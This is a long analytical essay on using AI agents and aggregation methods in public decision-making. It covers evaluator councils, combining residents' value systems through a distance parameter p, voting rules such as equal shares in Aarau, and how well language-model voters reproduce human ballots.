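The council includes a *coherence check*, in which Claude Sonnet 4 scores from 0 to 1 how far an evaluator's reasoning rests on its assigned value. Claude receives the reasoning and a definition of the value, but not the evaluator's ranking or the debate. An evaluator normally gives two points to its first choice and one to its second. The system multiplies these points by the evaluator's coherence score, so an evaluator with a score of 0.6 gives its first choice 1.2 points.

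The check lowered concentration from 46.1% to 40.8% in the child welfare scenario but raised it from 22.9% to 26.6% in the housing scenario. The evaluators' votes stayed the same, so these figures presumably weight each vote by the evaluator's score. In the child welfare debates, the evaluators for pragmatism and simplicity had low scores and mostly sided with the majority, so reducing their weight helped the minority. In the housing debates, the two highest-scoring evaluators, for performance and risk tolerance, both usually favoured looser building rules, so giving them more weight strengthened that side.

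The rise on housing was small and might be chance. It matters more to an official that the weighting changed the winner in 19 of the 35 housing deliberations. The study recommends reporting the results with and without weighting, which seems the minimum. Repairing or replacing an evaluator that reasons badly from its value would be better. Otherwise people who care about simplicity lose influence because a designer gave their value a weaker model.

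The scores are fairly stable across models. GPT-5.2 scored a sample of the same reasoning, and its scores correlated with Claude's at 0.74 on child welfare and 0.88 on housing. But both models may give higher scores to reasoning that uses words associated with the value. An evaluator for security will sound faithful when it supports a "proven" programme, but will need more argument to defend a new one on the same grounds.

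### Three designs that failed

Before settling on this check, the researcher tried to get the evaluators to reconsider their own rankings. The idea came from the *Delphi method*, in which experts revise their judgements after seeing anonymous feedback.

In the earliest design, each evaluator saw a summary of everyone's criticisms. Many switched to whichever option nobody had criticised, often one that no evaluator had originally supported. The researcher then showed each evaluator only the criticism based on an opposing value, but some still abandoned their positions after a single counter-argument. In the final design, the evaluators reread their own reasoning and checked it against their assigned value, and none changed a vote in ten trial runs.

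The researcher concludes that models of this size either completely keep or give up a position, and never consider an objection and then reject it. This is the study's best evidence for debate capture. Larger models may behave differently.

The main experiment can't show how much of the agreement came from capture, because every evaluator had read the debate before voting. Having the evaluators vote both before and after the debate would have shown this. The researcher rewrote the child welfare options to sound equally attractive, and concentration stayed about the same, at 48.6%. This makes the wording a less likely cause, but it doesn't confirm the researcher's conclusion that the debate was responsible, since the models may simply favour giving families more help.

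### Variety without representation

Using different models clearly produced more varied votes, but that doesn't show that the votes represented the assigned values any better, because random voting would produce nearly as much variety. Seven evaluators who chose at random would have an average concentration of 28.8%, compared with 22.9% for the mixed council on housing.

The researcher's role setup gave three of the seven evaluators the same value, security. If their votes had followed from that value, they should mostly have agreed. But on child welfare, one consistently voted for established methods while another often drifted into arguing about performance. The study presents this as further evidence that mixing models produces diversity. The disagreement also suggests that the choice of model affected the votes at least as much as the value did.

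The votes of the pragmatism evaluator are another reason for caution. In the mixed council, this evaluator ran on Mistral-7B and put public housing first in 91% of the housing deliberations. Public housing also nearly always won when Mistral-7B played every role. The simplest explanation is that Mistral-7B favors public housing whatever value it is instructed to defend. As a next step, the researcher suggests rotating the models among the values, which would show whether votes depend on the model or the value.

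Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, ran 40 debates in which characters such as an idealist, a libertarian and a pragmatist drafted a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. One model family played every character in a debate, and the researchers varied the family across debates while keeping the characters the same. Z-AI's models devoted half their clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while GPT-OSS devoted 12%. If an official had asked for these characters' views, the answer would have depended heavily on which company's model played them.

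Half of the debates also included a character meant to oppose the others. With the Mistral and Elephant models, this opponent voted for every provision, and its proposals were cooperative even before the debate began. With Z-AI's model, it voted against 94% of provisions. An official using the compliant version in a policy debate would have seen no objections.

Even a faithful agent can have too much influence because of something as trivial as speaking order. In Ricaud and Galushko's debates, an expert on digital rights supplied 36% of the clauses whose source they could trace, while most other characters supplied about 15% each. They attribute this to the expert always speaking first, because the program loaded the characters alphabetically by file name.

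Mixing models is still a useful check. If the tenants' agent changes its recommendation when it runs on a different model, an official knows not to treat that recommendation as what tenants want. Even if the recommendation stays the same, the models may misrepresent tenants in the same way, so someone has to compare the agent's arguments with what actual tenants say. Nobody has made that comparison for the AI Council or KITA AI.

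## Combining many value systems into shared ones

A municipality may have estimates of several hundred residents' value systems, far more than an official can read. A program can combine them into one collective value system, or into a few that the official can compare. It has to combine both the importance people give to each value and their views of how well each option serves it.

### Distance and the parameter p

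Lera-Leri and colleagues look for the collective value system that is closest to the individual ones. For rankings of values, they measure the overall distance like this:

U_p = ( Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ |Rᵢ(j) − S(j)|^p )^(1/p)

Rᵢ(j) is the position that person i gives to value j, S(j) is that value's position in the collective ranking, and wᵢ is the weight of person i, normally the same for everyone. The program finds the S that minimizes U_p, then does the same for the matrices that relate values to options.

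The parameter p, which is at least 1, sets how heavily large disagreements count. At p = 1, a gap of 6 counts six times as much as a gap of 1, and at p = 2 it counts 36 times as much. As p approaches infinity, only the largest gap matters.

Suppose five people score the importance of a value as 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9:

| p | Collective score | Distance from each person | Total distance | Largest distance |
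|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (the median) | 1, 1, 0, 0, 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 (the mean) | 2, 2, 1, 1, 6 | 12 | 6 |
| ∞ | 5 (the midpoint) | 4, 4, 3, 3, 4 | 18 | 4 |

Moving the collective score from 2 to 3 brings it one point closer to one person and one point further from the other four. At p = 1 this makes the result worse, because the total distance grows by three points. At p = 2 it is an improvement, because shortening the longest gap lowers the sum of squared distances by more than lengthening the four short ones raises it. At p = ∞ the collective score is halfway between the lowest and highest scores, and the three people in between have no effect on it.

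Earlier researchers could compute only the two extremes of this family. Lera-Leri and colleagues rewrote the problem as a standard type of regression, which existing algorithms can solve for any p.

### Testing the labels "utilitarian" and "egalitarian"

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and p = ∞ egalitarian. They took the labels from earlier work, including González-Pachón and Romero (2016), *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles*, which derives three ethical principles as special cases of minimising such a distance. Setting p = 1 minimises the total distance, as Bentham would want the greatest total welfare, while p = ∞ does the most for the worst-off person, as Rawls would want. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave out the Marxian principle because it often has no solution.

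The labels made more sense in the older work on group decisions. *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems* (Yu, 1973) started from each person's utility and measured the group's regret about a decision. Lera-Leri and colleagues instead measure how far the collective value system is from what a person values. A tenant whose values match the collective ones exactly may still lose her home to the resulting policy, while someone with very unusual values may be hardly affected.

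The utilitarian label also fits poorly because the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) notes that a true utilitarian sum is biased towards the strong opinions of minority groups, because intense feelings add a lot to the total. In contrast, if the person who answered 9 had answered 900, the collective score at p = 1 would still be the median, 2. The median would be the utilitarian choice only if each person's loss grew in proportion to the distance between their answer and the collective score. If losses grew with the square of that distance, the utilitarian choice would be the mean, at p = 2.

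The egalitarian label is partly right. According to *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021), an egalitarian rule has to depend on whether satisfaction is equally distributed, and at p = ∞ the five people above end up almost equally far from the result. But Rawls was concerned with people who have the least, and the person at 9 may be rich.

At p = ∞, the formula picks out the largest gap on any single value, which may not belong to the person who disagrees most overall. Someone two places from the collective ranking on one value would count for more than someone 1.5 places away on all five. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) gives a version that avoids this by first calculating each person's total distance and then applying p. A low p is more accurately described as favouring typical views, and a high p as favouring unusual ones.

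### Results for the Dutch energy policy

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to 795 value systems from the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, with equal weight for everyone. These are the collective positions of the five values, where 1 is the most important:

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
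| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 2.51 | 2.78 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.97 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Cost-effectiveness and nature share first place at p = 1, cost-effectiveness leads from p = 2 to p = 10, and all five values tie at p = ∞. They presumably tie because each value had at least one person who ranked it first and another who ranked it last, so the midpoint is always 3, however the other 793 people ranked it. An official who chose p = ∞ to be fair to minorities would therefore learn nothing about what residents care about.

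The results for the matrices are worse. Each cell of a person's matrix is 1 or 0, so at p = 2 the collective cell is the share of people who consider the value relevant to the option. The highest shares were 45.2% for leadership paired with the option in which the municipality takes charge, 39.6% for self-determination paired with the option in which residents do it themselves, and 34.9% for nature paired with large-scale generation in a few places. Since no share reached half, every cell is 0 at p = 1, which implies that no value matters to any option. At p = ∞ every cell is 0.5, halfway between the 1s and the 0s, so neither extreme gives any reason to prefer one option to another.

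This is partly because Siebert and colleagues' program removed values that people hadn't mentioned in their comments. If residents had been asked directly which values were relevant, more cells would probably have exceeded one half.

Lera-Leri and colleagues also measured how much everyone else loses when the minority is included. For the rankings, going from p = 1 to p = ∞ cut the largest gap between a person and the collective ranking from 3 places to 2, and raised the average gap by up to 8%. That increase seems small, but the resulting ranking is the five-way tie. For the matrices, the largest gap fell from 1 to 0.5, while the average gap rose from close to zero to 0.5. Lera-Leri and colleagues describe this as a sevenfold increase, but the shares they report at p = 2 imply a starting average of about 0.09, so the average gap became about 5.4 times as large.

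### Results for 34 European countries

With data from the European Values Study, the choice of p can reverse a conclusion. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues first tried the method on this survey alone in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (2022), and the later study uses it again with 34 countries. The table gives the collective weight on religiosity (the rest goes to permissiveness) and the score for same-sex parents on permissiveness. It gives both first with all countries counting equally, then with countries counting by population.

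| p | Religiosity, equal | Religiosity, by population | Same-sex parents, equal | Same-sex parents, by population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | −0.054 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | −0.032 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | −0.029 | 0.015 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.077 | −0.077 |

When countries are weighted by population, the combined European value system favours permissiveness at p = 1 and p = 2 but religiosity at p = 3. The combined view of same-sex parents changes from favourable to unfavourable somewhere above p = 3. Large countries such as Germany, France and Britain lean towards permissiveness, and their size has more influence when p is low.

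At p = ∞, population makes no difference because the weights wᵢ drop out of the formula. The collective weight is 0.58, the midpoint between the Czech Republic (0.22) and Georgia (0.94). Compared with the population-weighted result at p = 1, this is closer to Georgia's value (a distance of 0.36 instead of 0.50) but further from Denmark's (0.34 instead of 0.20) and Germany's (0.22 instead of 0.08). A person in Germany might reasonably ask why Georgia should have so much influence.

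Each country's figure is also an average. A high p helps countries with unusual averages, but it doesn't help a religious minority in Denmark, because the researchers had already averaged that minority's views into the Danish figure.

### Choosing p

The same p can have different effects on different data. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore suggest that officials first find the *transition point*, the p whose result is equally far from the results at p = 1 and p = ∞. It was near 3 for the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 for the European data. Raising p made almost no further difference beyond 13 for the Dutch rankings and beyond 6 for the European weights. Plotting the results for different values of p is worthwhile because it shows officials how much depends on p, but it doesn't help them decide which p is right.

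Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend p = 1 for a citywide budget vote with high and representative turnout, and p = ∞ for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, which matter greatly to a few people with restricted mobility. For budget votes in which wealthier people are more likely to take part, they suggest an intermediate p, to give more weight to the values of people on low incomes.

The first recommendation is reasonable, but the other two rely too much on p. Raising p gives more influence to people with unusual values, regardless of their needs or incomes. At p = ∞, a resident who thinks ramps are a waste of money would have as much influence as a wheelchair user if both were at the extremes. Raising p also wouldn't help low-income residents whose values are close to the average. Increasing their weights wᵢ would correct for low turnout more directly.

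Another approach is to let the people affected choose p. Trevorrow and Ajmeri (2025), in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that a person's values and their idea of a fair procedure can differ. In their example, Charlie wants a metro station near his home but also thinks the city should do whatever benefits the most people. If stations go to the busiest districts instead of his, the outcome goes against his personal values but fits his principles.

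Their method, *hierarchical consensus*, first combines people's preferences between the utilitarian and egalitarian principles. This also requires a p, so the program repeats the calculation with p = 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on until the result barely changes, then averages the results to get a single p. In the second stage, it uses that p to combine people's values. Trevorrow and Ajmeri acknowledge that this doesn't fully remove bias, since the stopping point affects the average.

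The researchers tested the method on the 2016 European Social Survey, treating each country as one agent. The values were tradition and enjoyment, and the policy was an EU-wide social benefit scheme. The method chose p = 2.5. To compare it with four alternatives, they gave each country's vote to the collective value system closest to its own. Hierarchical consensus got 10 votes, the transition point of 2.2 got 7, p = 1 got 4, and the other two got 1 each.

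This is weak evidence for the method. Nobody actually voted, and the two leading results were almost identical. Rounded to two decimals, they differed only in the weight on tradition, which was 0.36 with hierarchical consensus and 0.35 at the transition point. The typical country was also closer to the transition point's result, with a median distance of 0.062 compared with 0.114. The transition point won the most votes in seven of eight further tests with invented preferences about principles.

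The survey question is a bigger problem. Trevorrow and Ajmeri counted people as egalitarian if they agreed that differences in living standards should be small in a fair society. Someone can want more equal incomes and still think the majority should decide how to achieve them. Trevorrow and Ajmeri say the question wasn't designed for this purpose, and a proper test would have to ask people how much influence unusual views should have.

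### When a single result represents nobody

No choice of p helps when people attach opposite meanings to the same value. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of security, which some people associate with gun control and others with owning a gun. Averaging their scores would produce a neutral view of guns that neither side holds. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest splitting the value into "public security" and "personal security", having people agree on the word's meaning first, or grouping people by interpretation and reporting a result for each group.

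Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, take the last approach. Each person has an agent that holds their value system and two limits on how far they will concede, one for the matrix of scores and one for the weights on the values. The agents exchange information in rounds, and each agent i updates its matrix X by this rule:

Xᵢ(t+1) = P[ Xᵢ(t) + ε Σⱼ (Xⱼ(t) − Xᵢ(t)) + α(t) ∇uᵢ(Xᵢ(t)) ]

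In words, each round goes like this:

1. The agent finds its neighbours, the agents j whose current value systems are close enough to its own to satisfy the limits of both.
2. It moves a small step towards them, with ε setting the size of the step.
3. It moves part of the way back towards its person's original scores. The term ∇uᵢ gives the direction, and α(t) sets the size of the step, which shrinks over time.
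4. If a score has gone outside the permitted range, P returns it to the nearest permitted value.

The agent updates its weights in the same way. Because the pull towards the original scores fades, agents that stay connected eventually agree. Agents that are too far apart never connect, so the process can end with several groups, each with its own agreement.

With the five scores from before and a limit of 3, the people at 1, 1, 2 and 2 would agree on 1.5 if they all gave the value the same weight. The person at 9 would have no neighbours and stay at 9. With a limit of 10, all five would be connected and agree on 3, the same as the mean at p = 2.

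People don't all have the same pull on the agreement. The researchers define the utility that agent i gets from a matrix as

uᵢ(X) = − Σ ( (x − xᵢ) / (1 − ωᵢ) )²

where the sum runs over all the scores in the matrix, xᵢ is the person's original score, and ωᵢ is the weight they give to the value concerned. The more someone cares about a value, the more it costs them to give way on it. In the paper's example, four friends rate the safety of a private car at 7, 3, 3 and 1, with weights on safety of 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4. The mean is 3.5, but if all four agreed on a common score it would be about 3.1, because the friend who cares most about safety pulls four times as hard as the one who cares least.

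### How far the limits protect people

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues intend the limits to ensure that nobody ends up in an agreement they would reject. The update rule doesn't guarantee this, because it compares agents' current positions and never checks how far an agent has moved from where it started. Suppose five people score a value at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, each with a limit of 3 and equal weights. Each score is within 3 points of the next, so everyone gradually moves to 4. The people who started at 0 and 8 end up 4 points from their original scores, which is more than their limit allows. A designer could fix this by having an agent leave a group whose agreement is too far from its original value system.

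In the experiments, the researchers also gave everyone the same limit, such as the median distance between all pairs of participants, instead of using limits that people had chosen. The results show how the method behaves with stricter or looser limits, but not how far a resident of Súdwest-Fryslân would concede.

Privacy is another intended benefit, because agents share information only with neighbours and no central server holds everyone's values. But in the experiments every agent could access every other agent in each round. An agent also has to compare value systems to identify its neighbours, so a private version would need a way to do this without revealing those value systems.

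### Eight agreements on energy, two on family life

For the Dutch data, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues used 876 value systems and four limits, taken from the distances between participants:

| Limit | Groups | Average distance between members' matrices | Average distance between members' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Median | 8 | 0.84 | 0.08 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1.86 | 0.12 |
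| Maximum | 1 | 2.47 | 0.25 |

The strictest limit produced one large group and many tiny ones, often with a single member. The researchers prefer the eight groups that the median produced, because members do nearly as well as they do with 45 groups and an official has far fewer agreements to read.

They then used a standard formula to rank the six energy options for each of the eight groups. Becoming a major energy supplier for the country came last in one group but first in two others, which is surprising because it was the least popular option in the consultation. The groups that favour it may be very small, but the published results don't include the groups' sizes or compare the rankings with the points members gave. That comparison would be an easy way to check whether an agreement represents them.

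On the European survey, this time with 36 countries, the median limit produced two groups, one mainly of Eastern European countries plus Italy and Portugal, and the other mainly of Western European countries. On permissiveness, one group scores same-sex parents at −0.38 and the other at 0.32. The single result from Lera-Leri and colleagues at p = 2 with equal weights was −0.03, almost exactly halfway between the two scores and far from both. The paper attributes the higher scores to the more religious group, but this looks like a labelling mistake, since the country data give 0.46 for Denmark and −0.60 for Georgia.

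### Why more groups fit better

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that their method substantially improves individual utilities compared with both p = 1 and p = ∞. Allowing more groups makes such improvement easy, since 876 groups of one person each would fit everyone perfectly without requiring any agreement.

The comparison also favours the new method because of how it measures utility. Utility is minus the squared distance from a person's own value system, weighted by what they care about, and the new method maximises exactly that within each group. The results at p = 1 and p = ∞ minimise other distances, so they would do worse on this measure even with a single group. The single agreement produced by the largest limit is a fairer baseline for judging how much the extra groups help. Stricter limits give more people high utilities than that baseline does, especially for the weights,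 but any sensible way of dividing people up should give a closer fit.

A better test would penalise unnecessary groups. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* does this by scoring both *representativeness*, which is how well each group's value system reproduces its members' preferences, and *conciseness*, which is how different the groups' value systems are from one another. Splitting a group into two near-copies may slightly improve representativeness, but it sharply lowers conciseness.

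Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that groups agree on what each value means and differ only in their priorities, which also makes the groups easier to compare. An official can say that one group puts nature first and another puts cost first. In the method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues, two groups can also disagree about which options are good for nature. This may be more realistic, but it is harder to summarise.

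### One policy for several groups

A government must often adopt a single policy even when it has several agreements. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could adopt different policies in areas where different groups are concentrated. This might work for letting some villages generate their own energy, but not for becoming a national energy supplier, which would affect the whole municipality's landscape and budget. The program also groups people by values alone, so the members of a group may live anywhere. European family law suits the method better, because each country can keep its own rules.

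Even when there has to be one policy, separate agreements show an official which groups it would disappoint and on which values, which a single average hides. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also mention using the groups to target electoral campaigns, which residents who took part in an energy consultation may not welcome.

### Keeping group decisions close to individual ones

A collective value system can be close to everyone's values and still lead to decisions that nobody would make. This invented example concerns the apartment towers beside the station. Ann and Ben each weigh two values and score the towers on both, from −1 to 1:

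| | Ann | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on affordable housing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weight on neighbourhood character | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Towers' effect on affordable housing | 0.2 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Towers' effect on neighbourhood character | −1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Total score for the towers | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.4 |

Ann thinks the towers would help a little with what she cares about and do great harm to something she hardly cares about. Ben thinks the same with the two values reversed. Both narrowly support the towers, yet averaging their value systems leads to a firm rejection. With two people, p = 2 and p = ∞ both give this average. This happens because the method combines the weights and the scores separately, which loses the connection between what each person cares about and what they expect to happen.

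Abia Alonso and colleagues propose a principle that rules this out. *Minimal decision divergence* requires decisions based on the collective value system to be as similar as possible to those based on each person's own. A designer could apply it by keeping the distance-based method but treating two value systems as close only if they lead to similar decisions. The distance between Ann's and Ben's value systems would then be zero on the question of the towers, and the program would look for a collective value system that also supports the towers.

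Nobody had built such a method when researchers proposed it. They expect it to need more data and computing than a general-purpose method, perhaps more than is practical, because the program has to work out the decisions that follow from every value system it considers. It would still need a value for p, the parameter that sets whether, when residents' decisions conflict, the program gives more weight to keeping the total divergence low or to protecting the person whose decisions differ most.

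Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say that their limits on concession implement the principle. The limits help in cases like Ann and Ben's, because two people with such different value systems would probably end up in separate groups. But similar value systems can still lead to different decisions, as with the two drivers who took different routes only because they weighted their values differently. Limiting the distance between value systems makes different decisions less likely but can't prevent them.

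If a city is choosing among six known options and wants to match people's own decisions, it could count those decisions and skip the collective value system. The value system becomes more useful when a new option appears after the consultation, or when officials want to estimate the views of people who didn't vote. In those cases, the city has few individual decisions to check the system against, so it should first test the system on options that residents have already judged.

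## Choosing policies by vote and the effect of the voting rule

Two reasonable voting rules can lead to different policies from the same ballots, so Hofweber and colleagues want the rule to suit the value at stake. Their example is deciding where to put several polluting power plants. They give no numbers, and adding some makes the example less straightforward.

### Five power plants

Suppose a region has five districts of 100 people each and needs five plants. Each plant does 2 units of harm to each person in its district and none to anyone else. The region can put all five plants in one district, Eastside, or one in each district.

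| | All five in Eastside | One in each district |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to each Eastside resident | 10 | 2 |
| Harm to each other resident | 0 | 2 |
| Total harm | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Votes | 400 | 100 |
| Votes weighted by harm | 800 | 800 |

In a majority vote, everyone outside Eastside prefers no plant nearby, so Eastside gets all five by 400 votes to 100. Hofweber and colleagues suggest that a fairer rule, which weights each vote by how badly the decision would affect the voter, might prevent this. Each Eastside resident would suffer 8 more units of harm with five plants than with one, so Eastside's votes total 100 × 8 = 800. Each of the other residents would suffer 2 more units with one plant than with none, so their votes total 400 × 2 = 800, and the vote is tied.

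This happens because weighting votes by harm always favours the option with the least total harm, and here the total is the same wherever the plants go. The weighted vote favours spreading them only if harm rises faster than the number of plants. If five plants did 15 units of harm to each Eastside resident instead of 10, spreading would win 1,300 to 800. If the first plant did more damage than each later one, say by ruining the view, and five did only 6 units of harm, spreading would lose 400 to 800.

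The result also depends on what "affected" means. If each vote counts in proportion to the worst harm the voter could suffer, Eastside wins by 1,000 to 800. But that calculation includes 2 units of harm that Eastside's residents suffer under either plan.

An official who wants to protect the worst-off can use a rule that selects the plan under which the worst-off person suffers least. That person suffers 10 units under one plan and 2 under the other, so this rule selects the plan that spreads the plants out. Weighting votes by harm serves total welfare, which doesn't always coincide with fairness. It also requires someone to measure everyone's harm on the same scale, and people who report their own harm have a reason to exaggerate.

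### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that limits what any rule based on rankings can do. Suppose at least two people rank three or more options, and a rule combines their rankings into one for the group. Arrow's theorem says that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of rankings, and its results are consistent. If the group ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it also ranks X above Z.
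2. If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group.
3. The group's order of X and Y depends only on how people order those two, and not on where they put a third option.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always follows whatever everyone else wants.

Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, summarises the theorem as showing that no voting system is perfect. That is fair, but the theorem applies only to choices among three or more options. When there are only two, as with the plans for the power plants, majority rule meets every condition.

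It also matters less when people's rankings follow a pattern. Suppose nine residents each have a favourite arsenic limit and like other limits less the further they are from it. Two prefer 3 ppb, two prefer 5, three prefer 10 and two prefer 20. The middle resident in this order prefers 10, so 10 beats every other limit in a head-to-head vote. When preferences follow this pattern and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking.

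The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. The weighted vote on the power plants uses amounts of harm as well, so the theorem does not apply to it, provided that harm to one person is really comparable with harm to another.

Where the theorem does apply, no rule meets every condition, so an official who defends a rule has to say which condition it gives up. The Schulze method, for example, gives up the third. In the earlier example about social media, it ranked statement A above C, but C would win if someone withdrew B. Some rules break a condition only in unusual cases, so not all rules are equally arbitrary. An advisory system could apply several rules and report whether they agree, as they did when GPT-4o agents voted on Chicago's bus fares. If they agree, the official has less need to defend the choice of rule.

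### Greedy selection and equal shares

Cities that let residents vote on how to spend part of the budget can fund several projects at once. According to *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, most of them go through the projects from most votes to fewest and fund each one that fits the remaining budget. Researchers call this *greedy selection*.

Suppose nine voters have a budget of 90 to spend on four projects that cost 30 each. Six voters approve A, B and C, and the other three approve D. Greedy selection funds A, B and C, so a third of the voters get nothing they approved.

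The *method of equal shares* gives every voter an equal part of the budget, which can pay only for projects that the voter supports. It works like this:

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Set aside any project whose supporters don't have enough money left between them to pay for it.
3. Fund the remaining project with the most votes, and split its cost as equally as possible among its supporters.
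4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no affordable project remains.

In the example, each voter starts with 10. A costs its six supporters 5 each, and B costs them their other 5. They can't afford C, but the three supporters of D still have 10 each, which is exactly enough. The winners are A, B and D. (A, B and C are tied, so the method could equally fund any two of them.)

A supporter who can't pay a full share pays whatever they have left and counts as a fraction of a vote. If two supporters pay €10 each towards a €25 project and a third has only €5, the project has 2.5 votes. This gives priority to projects whose supporters have had little funded so far.

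Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, proposed the method along with a guarantee for groups with common interests. Roughly, if a group's share of the budget would pay for several projects that all its members approve, at least one member must get at least that many approved projects. The guarantee protects groups according to their size and gives no extra protection to people who are poor or who would suffer most.

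Equal shares can also be sensitive to small changes. *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares* gives an example with eleven voters and €1,100, in which one voter switches from the bike path to the outdoor gym:

| | Original ballots | After one voter switches |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | Bike path, gym | Gym, bike path |
| Equal shares | Bike path, playground, library | Gym, park, playground |

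The switch replaces two of the three winners under equal shares and none under greedy selection. In a city with thousands of voters, a single ballot would rarely matter this much. Equal shares also leaves €100 unspent in the first case and €250 in the second. Cities usually deal with this by running the calculation with a larger imaginary budget, so that the winners use up more of the real one.

### Aarau's 2023 budget

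The Swiss city of Aarau used equal shares in 2023 for a vote called Stadtidee, or "City Idea". Each of the 1,703 voters divided 10 points among at least three of 33 projects. Pournaras gives the budget as 50,000 Swiss francs, while *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) gives 55,000. Pournaras, who is also one of the three researchers behind the proposal for AI-mediated regulation, and his colleagues helped design the vote that they evaluated.

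Equal shares funded 17 projects. On the same ballots, greedy selection would have funded seven. Five of the city's 18 districts got more projects than they would have under greedy selection, and none got fewer. The biggest loser was "Wild bees' paradise", which was the third most popular project but would have taken 40% of the budget. Two Polish towns that used equal shares in the same year had similar results:

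| | Winners, equal shares | Winners, greedy | Budget share of a popular project that lost | Voters who supported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarau | 17 of 33 | 7 | 40% | 33.6% |
| Świecie | 17 of 22 | 9 | 36.6% | 24.4% |
| Wieliczka | 30 of 64 | 23 | 10% | 8.9% |

In all three places, the popular project would have used a larger share of the budget than the share of voters who supported it. Even by spending all their money on it, its supporters couldn't have paid for it unless the city increased the imaginary budget enough.

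The number of winning projects isn't a good measure of success, because seventeen small projects may be worth less to a city than one large one. The share of each voter's choices that won has a similar flaw, since it rises when the same money pays for more projects. Nelissen (2023) makes a more balanced comparison across 35 budget votes in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*. Equal shares did better than greedy selection on every fairness measure studied, but total voter satisfaction was slightly lower.

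Aarau's residents seemed to like equal shares. Among people surveyed both before and after the vote, support for it over greedy selection rose from 54% to 80%, and the share who found it fairer rose from 45% to 89%. But the first survey asked about a simple invented vote and the second about the real results, so the answers aren't directly comparable. In the second survey, only 53% said they understood how equal shares calculates the winners. Only 41% thought it fair that popular projects have a harder time getting funded, a much less favorable response than the 89% suggests.

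The method may also have changed what people proposed. Residents knew about it when they submitted their ideas, and the average project asked for about 14% of the budget, roughly half the usual share in 345 earlier votes elsewhere. By the end of 2024, the city had completed nine of the 17 winners and given more time to five others. The remaining three could not be done, mostly because of feasibility or cost.

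### Decisions that come in a series

A single arsenic limit can't be divided among groups the way a city budget can, but a minority can still get its way in some of a series of decisions. Under ordinary voting rules, if 60% of voters have similar views, that group gets what it wants every time. In *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, Peters writes that giving minorities a share of the decisions matters most where AI models vote for people so often that nobody could follow every vote.

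Peters recommends an alternative from the 1890s, Phragmén's rule, which favours options popular with people who have won few earlier votes. If 30% of voters can always agree on an option, the rule gives them a decision they approve at least 30% of the time. He and two colleagues tried proportional rules on models trained to predict people's judgements about what a self-driving car should do in a crash. The proportional rules produced decisions that reflected several moral perspectives, while a standard rule followed the majority. Peters calls this evidence preliminary.

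Phragmén's rule would also help Eastside if the region chose a site for one plant at a time and each resident approved every district except their own. After Eastside got the first plant, the rule would put the second somewhere else. If officials instead put the two complete plans to a single vote, the rule would have no earlier losses to take into account, so how officials divide up a decision can matter as much as which rule they use.

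### AI voters in Aarau and the United States

Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, used Aarau's data to study what happens if language models fill in the ballots. They created more than 50,000 AI voters, each with a real person's characteristics, such as age, education and political views. For Aarau, they also told the model which kinds of project the person favoured and what sort of result they hoped for. They then compared each AI ballot with the person's own.

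| Vote | Options | People | Match between AI and human ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national elections, 2012 to 2020 | 2 | 17,010 | 84.5% |
| Aarau, practice vote in a survey | 5 | 3,314 | 28.0% |
| Aarau, real vote | 33 | 505 | 5.68% |

The 363 real-world elections in the paper's summary (21 + 207 + 135) are repeated counts of the ballots from these three sources, not separate votes. The counts differ in the model, personal data, ballot format and voting rule used.

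They measured the match by comparing projects in pairs. If someone approved the playground and not the car park, the AI ballot matches on that pair only if it also approves the playground and not the car park. With 33 projects this is a demanding test, so a low score is less damning than it looks. It is still very low. If the score is the share of a person's pairwise preferences that the AI ballot reproduces, as the paper's description suggests, an AI that approved three projects at random would get

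3/33 × 30/32 = 8.5%

on an approval ballot. In the practice vote, approving two of the five projects at random would give 30%. The AI ballots in Aarau therefore seem to have contained little information about individual voters.

The language models' votes also depended on the ballot format. When the same people filled in different kinds of ballot, their choices were 97.1% consistent, compared with 71% to 76% for four of the models.

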